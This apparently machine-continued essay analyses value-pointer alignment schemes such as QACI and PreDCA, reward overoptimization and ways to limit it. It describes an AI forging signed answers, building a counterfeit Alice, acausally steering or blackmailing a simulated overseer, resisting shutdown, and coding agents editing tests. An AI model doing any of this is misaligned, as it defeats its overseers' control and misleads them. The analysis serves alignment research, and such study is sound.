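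If Alice signs an answer during the week, the preference for early matches should select it. But suppose that under some hypothesis the altered question alarms her so much that she never signs anything. The designers launch the AI anyway, and a year later it signs an answer. The AI's answer is then the earliest match. It has very little weight because it comes so late, but after the formula rescales the weights, it gets the whole vote for that location of the question.

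This is an inference from the published formula. A deadline would prevent it, but the designers would have to define the deadline inside altered worlds, where the data in μ₂ may differ.

#### Who calculates the signature?

The signature also depends on where the hashing happens. Leake and Persson don't yet have a formal way to check that it happens outside the AI and outside f and g, the programs that read and replace files.

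If f calculates the hash, it can turn any stray string into a signed answer. For example, it could read some bits from an old disk, put the correct hash in front of them, and return the result as though someone had written it. The penalty on computing steps might not prevent this, even though the hash is deliberately slow, because Leake and Persson's formula counts f's steps only on worlds into which g has already inserted a file. A program with two modes could read inserted files directly and calculate hashes only in the world where it is searching for an answer, so it would incur no time penalty for the hashing.

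Such a program takes more bits to describe than one that simply reads Alice's file, so it should lose if she has written the file. The danger is greatest when she hasn't, as with the late forgery.

An AI could even cause trouble unintentionally. While trying to work out what the formula would return, it may calculate hashes for many possible answers. Its memory would then contain correctly signed strings, and the formula has no rule to distinguish them from files on Alice's desk.

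Leake suggests that the formula might not need a compute-intensive hash if it required f and g to be agents trying to locate the file in the way the designers want. That would exclude a program that invents signatures, but the formula would then need definitions of "agent" and of what the designers want, which is the kind of reference it was meant to avoid.

#### Why the AI can't be its own precursor

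PreDCA has no answer file to forge. The AI also can't qualify as its own precursor, because it can't act until its code is running.

The test also excludes anything the AI later creates, because the AI looks for precursors without assuming that it will follow any particular policy. Suppose the AI could build a flattering assistant and name that assistant as its user. Whether the assistant runs depends on what the AI decides, so the assistant's program doesn't run in this calculation and never becomes a candidate.

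This exclusion is stronger than QACI's because it doesn't depend on dates or signatures. It doesn't cover older AI models, because they existed independently of the new AI's choices. PreDCA leaves those to its classifier. The exclusion also doesn't restrict what a legitimate precursor may want. If the AI correctly identifies Alice but infers that her only goal is "whatever the AI decides", the AI's own decisions still determine the goal it takes from her.

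### Alice hands over her answer

Say Alice is working on an answer and asks the AI to check her arithmetic. She has written that 17% of 2,340 is 379.8, and the AI corrects it to 397.8. The AI did part of the work, but this delegation is harmless because the right result doesn't depend on what the AI says, and Alice can confirm it by hand.

Next, Alice asks the AI to choose her values and signs whatever it returns. Her values are now defined as whatever the AI chooses, and the AI's goal is to make the choice that best serves her values. Any set of values that is best served by the AI choosing it satisfies both conditions, whether it favors hospitals or paperclips. Alice still signs the answer, but it no longer contains any information about her.

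The difference is whether something other than the AI's reply determines if the reply is correct. Arithmetic determines whether a sum is correct, but if a list is defined as "the values the AI chose for Alice", whatever values the AI chooses are correct by definition.

Most real requests would fall somewhere in between. Suppose that Alice alone would rate a plan at 0.6. She gives her own judgment 10% of the weight and the AI's report 90%, and the AI has to report the rating V that results (the numbers are invented). Then

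V = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × V,

and the only solution is V = 0.6. Even a small share of her own judgment settles the matter. If she gives herself no weight, the equation becomes V = V, and every rating from 0 to 1 is a solution.

However, this works only if the AI must report a rating consistent with the result. An AI free to report any rating would report 1, because that gives the plan the highest rating, 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.96.

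If Alice delegates to a different AI with fixed goals of its own, nothing is circular. The pointer now in effect identifies that other AI, which may be just as bad for her.

Alice can also leave many decisions open while the pointer still identifies her. Leake expects a reasonable person to ask for a world in which people can keep reflecting and choosing their own values, instead of fixing today's preferences forever. If Alice gives that answer, she delegates nearly every later decision, but she still decides who will make those decisions and under what conditions. An AI that manipulated everyone would violate her answer.

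#### Delegation inside the simulation

Christiano's proposal gives a hypothetical Alice computers and time, and she may well use them to build an AI to help her. She would then be delegating to that AI the problem of values that the designers had delegated to her.

*Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a critique from 2012, objects to the first of these steps. It argues that Christiano made the outsourcing precise but left the extrapolation of values unspecified. It recommends that researchers work out how humans make decisions, idealize that procedure by its own standards, and build the result into an AI. No simulated person would then be able to delegate the answer, although the researchers might still be tempted to let an AI judge which idealization was best.

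Someone replied on the same page that only the indirect approach had a viable way to make progress so far. They acknowledged that separating the person from the rest of the world was difficult, but expected clever tricks to solve it. On this view, delegation isn't a fault in itself as long as somebody eventually does the work.

QACI lets Alice pass work to other counterfactual versions of herself, which could go on forever if each one asked the next. Leake has the process stop when one of them begins an answer with an agreed phrase meaning that she has finished. Alice can also arrange her questions in a large graph without loops, so that if one version of her gets hit by a truck, the others can carry on. But even if the graph has no loops and the process ends properly, the reference can still be circular if the final answer depends on the AI, as in "score each action by whatever the AI would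 prefer".

### The AI influences a hypothetical Alice

In the remaining route, Alice knows that an AI will act on her verdict, so she tries to predict what it will do. She is in a simulation that the AI may never run, and she receives no messages from it. This route requires no forged file or request for help.

Suppose Alice can choose a demanding goal for the AI, such as ending disease, or an easy one, such as keeping a number in the AI's memory at its maximum. The AI expects to score 0.6 on the first and 1.0 on the second (invented numbers). It adopts a policy of doing nothing if she picks the demanding goal and ending most diseases in return if she picks the easy one. If Alice predicts this policy correctly, she may decide that the easy goal would lead to a better outcome. The AI then gets a goal that suits it without ever having communicated with her.

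Philosophers call this sort of influence acausal. The AI's choice and Alice's prediction both depend on the same reasoning, much as two calculators show the same result for the same sum, but the choice doesn't cause the prediction. Under causal decision theory, an agent counts only the effects its action would cause, so the AI would ignore a hypothetical Alice's predictions. Under functional decision theory, an agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and considers everything that depends on that output, including other people's predictions of it. An AI that reasons this way could see a reason to adopt the policy above.

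#### The 2012 discussion

LessWrong readers discussed this danger when Christiano presented his proposal there in 2012. Christiano had remarked that the hypothetical process would probably output a single number, which the AI would try to control, rather than a description of a goal.

One participant replied that this might lead the AI to use acausal control to make the hypothetical human output a definition that is easy to maximize. On further thought, the participant called this "a pretty strong argument against the whole 'indirect normativity' idea", one that applied regardless of what kind of object the human was supposed to output.

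The opposing reply was that the AI can't control a program that takes no input from it. The participant who made it called the situation a reverse AI box problem, because the people inside the simulation must keep the AI out, whereas people outside a box usually have to keep it in. The hypothetical process should therefore take no input and output its result blindly. It also shouldn't run the outer AI internally, for the same reason it shouldn't run any other dangerous AI.

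Christiano answered that the people inside would let the AI in once they were powerful enough, because that was how they would control it. For instance, they might define a utility function that refers to the AI.

The defender of the sealed process then argued that the AI is supposed to control the final utility value, since that is what it means to pursue a goal, but not the simulated researchers who prepare the definition of that value. Another commenter asked how researchers who output a utility function differ from researchers who run one inside the simulation and return its value. In the second case, the definition would already contain the AI, explicitly or implicitly. The defender's distinction might therefore be only a safety rule, which the researchers could drop once they understood enough theory to simulate the AI safely.

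Both sides seem partly right. A process without input has a fixed output, which rules out messages, bribes and carefully chosen questions, but not acausal influence, which needs no input. Forbidding the process to run the AI helps more, but Alice may be able to guess the AI's policy without running it, as people guess what a rival company will do. To be safe from this influence, she would also have to keep such guesses from changing her verdict. Yet she needs some predictions about the AI to give it useful instructions. She can reasonably consider what it is able to do, but not what it will refuse to do unless she gives it an easier goal.

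#### Bargaining and blackmail

A follow-up post, *an argument against indirect normativity*, reports a further objection that Christiano agreed was serious. The post omits the details because they involve "basilisks", the forum's term for arguments in which a possible future AI threatens people who have merely thought about it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied there that blackmail could let a distant attacker take over any AI whose designers hadn't prepared for it, including one with directly specified goals. He therefore didn't see this as a defect specific to Christiano's approach. He also said that nobody yet knew how to describe an arrangement in which blackmail never benefits the blackmailer.

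Another commenter on *an argument against indirect normativity* doubted that anyone could define blackmail separately from ordinary hard bargaining. The hypothetical researchers could decline to bargain until they understood how, and they could notice any problem that people had already noticed. The commenter was more worried that the AI evaluating the goal would have a bad decision theory and lose a bargain with someone else.

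That is a good reply if Alice recognizes the danger before she starts to reason about the AI's threats, but it is weaker if she discovers the danger by making a prediction that frightens her.

#### QACI's fixed scoring function

Leake's QACI uses the idea of a process without input by giving the AI a fixed mathematical expression that scores actions. The AI can be wrong about the scores, but it can't change them.

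The designers also write the first question themselves, as a fixed request for a good scoring function. If the AI could choose the question, it might look for one that would manipulate Alice into giving a convenient answer.

Leake treats the fixed function as only partial protection. The AI's hardware still exists in the world, so the designers have to isolate it well enough that the AI can affect the world only through its chosen action. The AI halts after that one action, which Leake expects will be to build and launch a better AI. The function must not score that successor well unless its goals are good, so the outcome still depends on what Alice wrote.

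Alice's answer can still depend on what she predicts about the AI, and QACI makes this especially likely. The real question is random data, so if Alice sees a readable question, she knows at once that she is in a counterfactual and that an AI will act on her reply. Leake's list of possible adversaries also includes AIs that QACI itself might produce, so the decision theory Alice is supposed to work out would have to resist them too.

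Christiano later took a different approach to a related problem. He wanted the people whose judgments define the goal to be indistinguishable from real people living ordinary lives, so that none of them would conclude they were hypothetical. Someone who doesn't know an AI is waiting for her verdict has little reason to bargain with it. But he recognized that these people might look for clues about which possible future they were in, and rate that future too highly because they wanted to exist.

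Leake would rather choose people who can cope with knowing that they exist only in an AI's hypothesis. In the dialogue about QACI, one character worries that Alice might go mad on learning this. Another replies that some people understand the situation well enough to act correctly anyway, and claims to be one of them.

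## Why strong optimization makes ambiguity worse

An imperfect pointer can still be useful. If it puts most of its weight on Alice and a little on someone else, she may lose very little, however capable the AI is. But this depends on assumptions that a strong optimizer can break.

### A small error with a small cost

Suppose Alice has weight 1 − e and a wrong referent has weight e. Both score every action from 0 to 1. Alice gives action x the score A(x), the wrong referent gives it W(x), and the AI picks the action with the highest weighted average:

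M(x) = (1 − e)A(x) + eW(x).

Let b be Alice's favorite action and c the one the AI chooses. Because the AI chose c, M(c) is at least as high as M(b):

(1 − e)A(c) + eW(c) ≥ (1 − e)A(b) + eW(b).

Rearranging gives Alice's loss:

A(b) − A(c) ≤ [e / (1 − e)] × [W(c) − W(b)].

The last bracket can't exceed 1, so Alice loses at most e/(1 − e). This limit is about 0.01 for e = 0.01 and 0.25 for e = 0.2. At e = 0.5 it reaches 1 and gives Alice no protection.

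This bound doesn't depend on the number of available actions, so Alice loses at most e/(1 − e) whether the AI considers ten plans or a trillion. The bound also holds for several wrong referents with a combined weight of e, because their average score still lies between 0 and 1.

A loss of 0.01 on Alice's scale may not be small to her. If she reserves 0 for centuries of torture, everything that could happen in an ordinary life might fall between 0.99 and 1. The AI could then ruin her life without exceeding the bound.

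### Unbounded scores

If the wrong referent's scores can differ by as much as R instead of 1, the bound becomes eR/(1 − e). With e = 0.01 and R = 100, the bound is slightly above 1, so Alice could lose everything.

For example, say the AI can either cure Alice's illness or make 1,000 copies of something the wrong referent likes. Alice scores the cure at 1 and the copies at 0. The wrong referent scores the cure at 0 and each copy at 1. If Alice's scores have a weight of 0.99 and the wrong referent's have a weight of 0.01, the cure gets 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 and the copies get 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so the AI makes the copies. A weaker AI that could make only 50 copies would choose the cure, because the copies would score only 0.01 × 50 = 0.5.

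Philosophers know this problem from the ethics of uncertainty. One rule for people who are unsure which moral theory is right is to weigh each theory's verdict by the probability that the theory is right. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker, 2024) explains that this rule inherits the problem of fanaticism, in which very unlikely possibilities dominate a decision because their stakes are enormous. Baker considers bounding the values, and also normalizing them so that different theories share a common scale.

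QACI already bounds its scores, because each answer has to rate actions between 0 and 1. But the bound removes information about how much a candidate cares. Someone who is almost indifferent between two plans can rate them 0 and 1, and so have as much influence as someone whose life depends on the choice.

### Searching until something fits

The mixture bound also takes the weights as given. Some formulas give each candidate a match score and let the best match alone determine the goal. Suppose the scores of false candidates follow a normal distribution, and Alice's score is four standard deviations above their mean. A random false candidate then has about a 1 in 32,000 chance of scoring higher than Alice.

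| False candidates examined | Expected number that beat Alice | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 27% |
| 1,000,000 | 32 | practically 100% |

An AI that examines 100 candidates will nearly always settle on Alice, while one that examines a million almost never will. If the million candidates exist, Alice was never the formula's best match, and the weaker AI serves her only because it stopped searching before it found a better one.

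More data about Alice would help. If her score were six standard deviations above the mean, there would be only a 0.1% chance that any of a million false candidates matched better. Requiring an exact match to a long file is stricter still, because no accidental string is likely to equal a question file of more than 268 megabytes.

These calculations apply only to accidental matches. A simulator or forger aims for a perfect score, so the normal curve can't predict how often simulators or forgers will appear.

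### Making a referent

A capable AI can also add its own candidate. Suppose the pointer selects whichever system currently fits Alice's recording best. Her brain has changed since the recording was made, so the AI might build a program that fits the recording better than she now does. It could design the program to give every action the AI takes a score of 1.

As with tampering, the AI prefers the counterfeit once it is likely enough to succeed. If honest help is worth 0.8, a successful counterfeit 1 and a failed one 0, the threshold is 80%. It is lower if failure is cheap. If the counterfeit works with probability p, and the AI can return to honest work worth 0.6 after a failed attempt, it prefers the counterfeit when

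p + 0.6(1 − p) > 0.8,

which is whenever p exceeds 50%.

The AI's behavior switches abruptly at the 80% threshold. An AI that would succeed at counterfeiting 75% of the time helps Alice as faithfully as if it had no interest in counterfeits, but a successor that would succeed 85% of the time makes a counterfeit. Both versions have the same goal and differ only in ability, so tests of the earlier one would have revealed nothing wrong.

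The mixture bound doesn't help because its proof uses the same e for both actions. If making a counterfeit raises the wrong referent's weight from 0.01 to nearly 1, the AI's chosen action can score nearly 1 even if Alice rates it 0.

One defense is to fix the candidates before the AI can affect them. PreDCA does this by excluding anything the AI creates, and QACI tries to do it by preferring early files. Another defense is to remove the AI's motive to interfere, as Armstrong does with the indifferent agent, though the designers would still need a formula that picks out Alice when nobody interferes.

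### Would a smarter AI know whom we mean?

One might expect ambiguity to shrink as AI improves, because a smarter AI should understand people better. It seems odd that a very capable AI would serve the wrong person when people around it could easily tell it whom the designers meant.

This is right about errors of inference, in which the AI is mistaken about the world, but it doesn't apply to errors of specification, in which the formula refers to the wrong thing even when the AI knows all the facts.

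Suppose the formula refers to "the person who typed this file", but Alice dictated the file and a colleague typed it. At first the AI gives Alice a 60% chance of being the typist. It then studies the rhythm of the keystrokes and lowers this to 1% (both numbers are invented). Alice's share of the goal falls by the same amount because the AI is better informed. The AI may also have learned that the designers meant Alice, but this doesn't raise her share, because the formula refers to whoever typed the file.

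*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates the same gap with an imaginary device that resets time until the future scores well on a function the user chose. The device has a regret button, and any future in which the user presses it gets a huge negative score. But if a burning beam falls and kills the user as they reach for the button, they never press it, and that future scores very well.

A forum post, *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?*, divides the task into two steps. Learning what people value is comparatively easy, and even a hostile AI would do it, since the knowledge would help it fool them. The hard part is giving the AI a goal that makes it look up those values in its model of the world and pursue them.

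A better version of the objection is based on language models. They usually act on what people mean, even when an instruction is badly worded, and nobody gave them a formula for "what people mean". This is evidence that training can produce a system that acts on people's intentions as well as understanding them, and a good reason to doubt that designers need a formal pointer. But it doesn't show that an AI built to maximize a formula would correct the formula's mistakes, because they aren't mistakes by the formula's standard.

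### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is usually stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens, and each has a plausible counterpart in a value pointer.

| Mechanism | Ordinary example | Counterpart in a pointer |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional: selecting for a measure also selects for its noise | A basketball team picks players by height alone | The best of a million matches owes part of its score to luck |
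| Extremal: the old relationship fails at extreme values | Wind speed stops rising with height in the usual way above a certain layer of the atmosphere | A test that worked on human beings meets a very different kind of mind |
| Causal: someone acts on the measure without affecting the goal | A teacher changes the grades | The AI makes a program that fits Alice's data |
| Adversarial: another agent exploits the measure | People breed cobras to collect a reward for dead ones | A simulator copies Alice's data |

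The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), which describes the regressional form as the easiest to beat because an AI can use Bayes' rule to allow for noise. The extremal form is harder to anticipate because a system's behavior changes sharply as it scales up.

A measure can help at first and do harm later. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible outputs. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their scores under an imperfect reward are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The worst output gets the highest score because it has an irrelevant feature that increases the reward.

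Suppose that before training, a model produces the first two outputs 49.5% of the time each and the third 1% of the time. Training multiplies each probability by exp(reward/λ) and then rescales the results to add up to 1, so a smaller λ means stronger optimization.

| Optimization | Share of the worst output | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.75 |
| Moderate (λ = 0.05) | 3% | 0.87 |
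| Strong (λ = 0.001) | almost 100% | 0.40 |

The reward is the same in every row. Moderate optimization mostly replaces the second output with the first, while strong optimization produces the third nearly every time because of its tiny advantage.

#### Early experiments and models

The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human ratings are expensive, a large "gold" reward model replaced the human raters. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy models on its labels, then optimized language models against the proxies. In one method, the language model generated n answers and the proxy selected the one it scored highest.

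The gold score rose and then fell. For this method it followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy and d is the square root of a standard measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from their original distribution. With α = 1 and β = 0.2 (invented values), the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. At d = 5, the whole gain has disappeared. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000.

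"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" gives evidence that more capable systems don't always over-optimize more. For models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting point, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. But the paper compared only these two sizes, both models searched for good answers in the same way, and neither could change the proxy.

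Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) had already produced similar curves in a mathematical model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their example, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but their measure includes only the first two. All four compete for limited resources. The system improves matters at first, then takes resources away from diversity and well-being until people are worse off than when it started. Under certain conditions on people's preferences and resources, optimizing any measure that omits an attribute people care about eventually does unlimited harm, provided that attribute can fall far enough.

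#### Thin and heavy tails

Whether optimizing a measure becomes harmful depends largely on how often extreme errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that it matters whether the error in the measure has a long tail. The paper calls Goodhart's law weak if over-optimizing the measure is merely useless and strong if it is harmful.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends this to cases in which the error depends on the goal. If both follow normal distributions and the goal varies more than the error, pushing the measure up keeps pushing the goal up. For instance, if the two are independent and the goal has four times the variance, about 80% of a very high score comes from the goal. In the paper's heavy-tailed example, a very high score almost always comes from a huge error, and huge errors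 tend to occur where the goal is low, so the goal's expected value falls toward zero as the required score rises. For one setting of the tail, doubling the required score cuts that expected value to a quarter.

Accidental false matches to Alice may well have thin tails, in which case more data would rule them out. Forgeries are more dangerous because someone can give them a very high score without making them any more like her.

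#### Results from 2026

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far it is worth optimizing for a given amount of data. Their answer is that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the distance the model may move from its starting point. Once K passes roughly log M, more optimization brings no further benefit and risks doing harm. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters, and the predicted dependence on data fitted the results closely. By this formula, 500 times as much data raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

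They compare the whole process to choosing the largest of many random draws using noisy comparisons. The search for Alice among false matches is similar, so this part of the mathematics should apply to pointers fairly well.

A proxy can also become useless without the true score falling. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a legal reasoning model on a reward for surface features of its answers. This proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 evaluations, while the true reward stayed near zero. Training pushed the surface features so far that the model's answers hit the length limit.

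The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that strong optimization moves a model toward kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the evaluator's judgments are least reliable. A pointer trained to recognize Alice among ordinary people would have a similar weakness if the AI could produce candidates unlike any person.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the most general recent argument. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes does worse than an AI that acts at random, unless the designers supply an enormous amount of information about what they want. An AI acting at random is useless but mostly harmless, because making large changes to the world takes competence.

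The amount of information is so large because the designers need to describe a long list of safe outcomes, since any one of them may be unattainable. For a coding agent that runs an energy grid, Marklund and colleagues suggest that each outcome might take terabytes to describe and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

The theorem assumes that knowing what people think of one outcome doesn't help predict what they think of another, or at least of one in a different group. Real values have far more structure, so the estimate of terabytes times billions is probably much too high.

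### From scores to people

In all these experiments and models, it is clear whose judgment counts, and the error lies in measuring that judgment. A pointer can also identify the wrong person, but no experiment has yet shown an AI's formal pointer moving from one person to another as optimization increases.

The models still suggest that picking out the wrong person may look harmless until the AI becomes powerful. Suppose the pointer picks out the technician instead of Alice. Both want clean water, working hospitals and no wars, so an AI that makes modest improvements for the technician will probably help Alice too. But Alice also cares about her brother and her garden, which mean nothing to the technician. These correspond to the neglected attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where a strong optimizer takes resources from such attributes for even a slight gain elsewhere.

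The evidence is weaker for manufactured referents. Gao and colleagues said that their results didn't cover adversarial behavior because their models weren't capable of it, and warned that the trends might not hold once models were. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a capable AI's easiest way to get a high score may be to act on the people who define it, but labels this its own inference from Gao and colleagues' results. Marklund and colleagues cite recent reports of coding agents that changed the tests they were supposed to pass. Changing a test file resembles making a referent, but it is much easier than making a convincing Alice.

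Marklund and colleagues' theorem may even count in favor of pointers. It applies when designers have to supply all the information about their values before the AI learns about its environment. A pointer lets the AI get most of that information from Alice, who is part of the environment, so the theorem's conclusion doesn't seem to apply if the pointer works. If it fails, though, the AI could end up optimizing values almost unrelated to its designers' values, which is Marklund and colleagues' standard of disaster.

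### Optimizing less

Designers could respond by building an AI that optimizes less strongly. *Embedded Agency* notes that "typical" outputs avoid the extremal form of Goodhart's law. Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' law: even a little information about people's values can improve on the starting point if designers limit optimization by the right amount.

One design of this sort is Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, from 2016. It takes a collection of ordinary plans, such as those a human might propose, ranks them by the goal and picks at random from the top fraction q. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the original collection. If one ordinary plan in a million involves making a counterfeit Alice, an AI that picks from the top 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing such a plan.

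This protection works even if nobody knows what is wrong with the pointer, but it limits good plans as much as bad ones. If one ordinary plan in a million would cure Alice's disease, the AI will find a cure at most once in 10,000 attempts. The risk also accumulates over time. If each decision has a 1 in 10,000 risk of producing a counterfeit, the chance of at least one counterfeit over 10,000 independent decisions is 63%.

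Limiting the distance from ordinary behavior has another weakness. Gao and colleagues point out that a very small but well-aimed change can alter a model's behavior substantially while staying within a small distance limit. In their experiments, a penalty on distance had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe an earlier proof that, when rewards have heavy tails, there is always a policy with an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a small distance penalty and a low true reward.

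Designers also need to know when to stop optimizing. Gao and colleagues could find the peak because they had the gold score. The designers of a pointer have no such score unless they can independently check what Alice thinks, and that check becomes less reliable once the AI can influence it.

### Acting cautiously under uncertainty

The AI could hold back when it is unsure who its referent is, instead of optimizing less in general. For example, it could act only if every plausible candidate prefers the plan to doing nothing. This rule would have saved Alice in the example with 1,000 copies, since she would have objected.

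But each additional candidate can block a plan. If 100 candidates each independently object to 1% of plans, 37% of plans survive. With 1,000 candidates, only about 0.004% do. Ignoring candidates below some minimum weight would keep the AI useful, but it might then ignore Alice. The rule also gives a veto to any simulator or blackmailer who can get their own candidate onto the list.

The AI could also ask people, or let them switch it off, whenever it was in doubt. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it gives Alice and the colleague equal chances of being the referent. Acting now would be worth 0.5 on average, and letting people take over would be worth 0.7. But if the AI could avoid being switched off, investigate, and then act for whichever person the formula identified, it might expect 0.95, so it would prefer to stay on. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. An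 AI that defers only because it is uncertain has no reason to defer once it has learned all it can, and it may resist being switched off before then. Deference would compare better if people were likely to restart an improved version of the AI, because that would raise the 0.7.

Regular correction by people seems more promising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in their model, a human who keeps updating the AI's goal can benefit from its work even though each version of the goal is incomplete. Marklund and colleagues likewise suggest that the AI should keep learning what people want while it acts. With a pointer, though, something must determine whose corrections the AI accepts. If the formula determines this, an AI that has picked out the technician will accept the technician's corrections and treat Alice's as interference. A physical control that works regardless of the formula's output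 would avoid this problem, but anyone who reached it could use it, as with a keyboard wired to the AI.

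## Comparing the schemes and auditing a pointer

Weaker optimization and regular corrections limit the damage a bad pointer can do, but designers still have to choose a pointer. The table below compares how the five schemes handle the five errors. "A" marks a cell based on a statement by the scheme's author, and "I" marks an inference from the scheme's written rules. "A+I" marks a protection the author describes, with an inferred gap.

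| | Copy or simulation | Someone nearby | Corrupted or coerced person | Larger system | The AI itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-record scheme | Exposed: a simulator can control the data. A | Partly protected: only signals at her brain count. I | Partly protected: nobody can reach her in the simulation, but she starts as recorded. I | Exposed: the universe may be the shortest program. A | Partly protected: the AI sends her nothing, but she may let it in. A |
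| QACI | Partly protected: early matches beat later fakes, not earlier ones. A | Exposed: anyone can sign an answer. I | Partly protected: the AI comes too late to corrupt her, but other people don't. A+I | Exposed: anything in the altered world can shape the answer. I | Partly protected: early answers win, but there is no deadline. A+I |
| PreDCA and its successors | Partly protected: a hypothesis needs exactly one user. A | Exposed: the rule rewards closeness. A | Partly protected: the AI's changes to her don't count, but other people's do. A+I | Partly protected: slow organizations fail, but her laptop may count as part of her. I | Excluded by assumption: nothing that depends on the AI can be a precursor. A |
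| MetaEthical.AI | Excluded by assumption: designers supply the brains. A | Excluded by assumption: designers supply the brains. A | Partly protected: it follows her deeper norms, which someone may have changed. A+I | Excluded by assumption: the input is a brain. A | Excluded by assumption: the AI isn't one of the brains. I |
| Assistance games | Excluded by assumption: designers choose the player. I | Exposed: a guest at the sensors becomes the player. I | Partly protected: her reward is fixed, but a forced act counts as free. I | Exposed: people who share the controls become one player. I | Excluded by assumption: the robot is a separate player. I |

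The last row describes a robot in a real kitchen. In the mathematical game, the definition specifies who the human player is, so a guest can't take her place.

MetaEthical.AI has the most cells marked "excluded", but only because it leaves someone else to identify the brains it uses. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, an introduction to the scheme, links to its open source code. Anyone can check from the code how the program uses the brains it receives, but not whether they are the right brains.

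Ten cells rest only on authors' statements, eleven rest only on inference, and none rests on an experiment. The authors seem to have thought hardest about interference by the AI. For example, QACI and PreDCA both protect Alice from corruption by the AI, and the gaps in that column concern interference by other people.

Marcus Ogren, who is married to Kosoy, would probably rate the third row more favorably. In a review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, he wrote that PreDCA's successor gives the AI "an unhackable pointer to human values". His best guess is that some version could come with a proof, given enough time and some assumptions about human psychology. The table describes the rules as they stand, without that proof.

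### Protections that conflict

QACI looks for a file partly to avoid a weakness in PreDCA, which looks for an agent. In *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, Leake worried that PreDCA might select a nearby fly instead of the user, or evolution, which helped bring the AI about. A file of several gigabytes solves this problem because neither flies nor evolution will match it bit for bit. But the file doesn't identify its author, so QACI could mistake a colleague at the keyboard for the user.

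PreDCA's successor would use a threshold for agency to exclude flies and lamps, but this also has a drawback. Kosoy's measure compares a policy with the shortest program that serves the same goal at least as well. A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* pointed out that such a program can be very short, since it needs only the goal and a general procedure for searching through plans.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice's goal and beliefs take 20,000 bits and the search procedure takes 1,000. If the search serves her goal better than she does, her score on this reading can't exceed 21,000 − 20,000 = 1,000, however clever she is. A threshold high enough to exclude simple machines might exclude Alice too. Kosoy agreed that the point was important and called the current measure a toy model. A realistic version would also count computing time, which would penalize the search heavily.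 The score of 70,000 in the earlier example is possible only if the measure counts computing time.

Protections based on time have a different weakness. A preference for early matches stops later forgers but not earlier ones, so QACI also checks that the question falls between its two collections of data. Leake and Persson compute one weight for how strongly the second collection appears in the question's future and another for how strongly the question appears in the second collection's future, and they require the first to be larger. Leake calls the method "a bit hacky". It is also a yes-or-no test, so weights of 0.0020 and 0.0019 pass just as well as 0.0020 and 0.

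Adding more data about our world would make forgery harder. The collections could include a copy of Wikipedia or a language model. Leake also considers letting the AI look up anything on the internet, treating the internet as one enormous fixed file. This might defeat an alien forger who produces files by brute force. But it would connect a powerful AI to the internet, and Leake thinks the security risks probably rule it out.

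The formula can also give its search too much information. One character in the dialogue suggests adding the data collections to the background information that QACI's programs share. Another objects that the programs could then return the collections as constants without finding them in the world, so they would pass the test even in a universe that didn't contain the data.

#### Pointing once or many times

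An answer in QACI can ask further questions, and each question could trigger a new search for the question file. Leake rejected this because mistakes might accumulate. If each search independently succeeded 99% of the time, all the searches in a chain of 100 would succeed only about 37% of the time.

Leake's formula instead passes the first location along to every later question. The whole chain then has a 99% chance of using the right location, but if the first search finds the wrong one, every later question goes there too. Searching again would give Alice's later answers some chance of exposing the mistake. Searching once is better for a long calculation that needs every step to be right.

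#### Choosing by hand

When designers supply the person's data directly instead of relying on a search, someone can still supply the wrong data. A hospital might send the wrong scan, or an engineer might load last year's. People can check for these familiar errors before the AI starts, which is an advantage over a formula that sums over all possible universes.

MetaEthical.AI also specifies by hand what counts as good reasoning. Ku argues that this protects against bias, because the program follows only the correct reasoning from a person's norms, while Christiano's scheme simulates the entire person, including the biases, and might drive the simulated person subtly insane. But if Ku's account of correct reasoning is wrong, nobody inside the program can object. In Christiano's scheme, a simulated Alice could notice that something was wrong and change her method.

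Designers could also try to exclude simulators by hand. *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform* suggests using knowledge about what other universes might contain to build an "atheist prior", which would exclude simulation hypotheses from the start, but warns that this might be very difficult in practice. The designers would need a rule for recognizing a simulation from its description, and any simulation the rule missed would have less competition than before.

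#### Several tests at once

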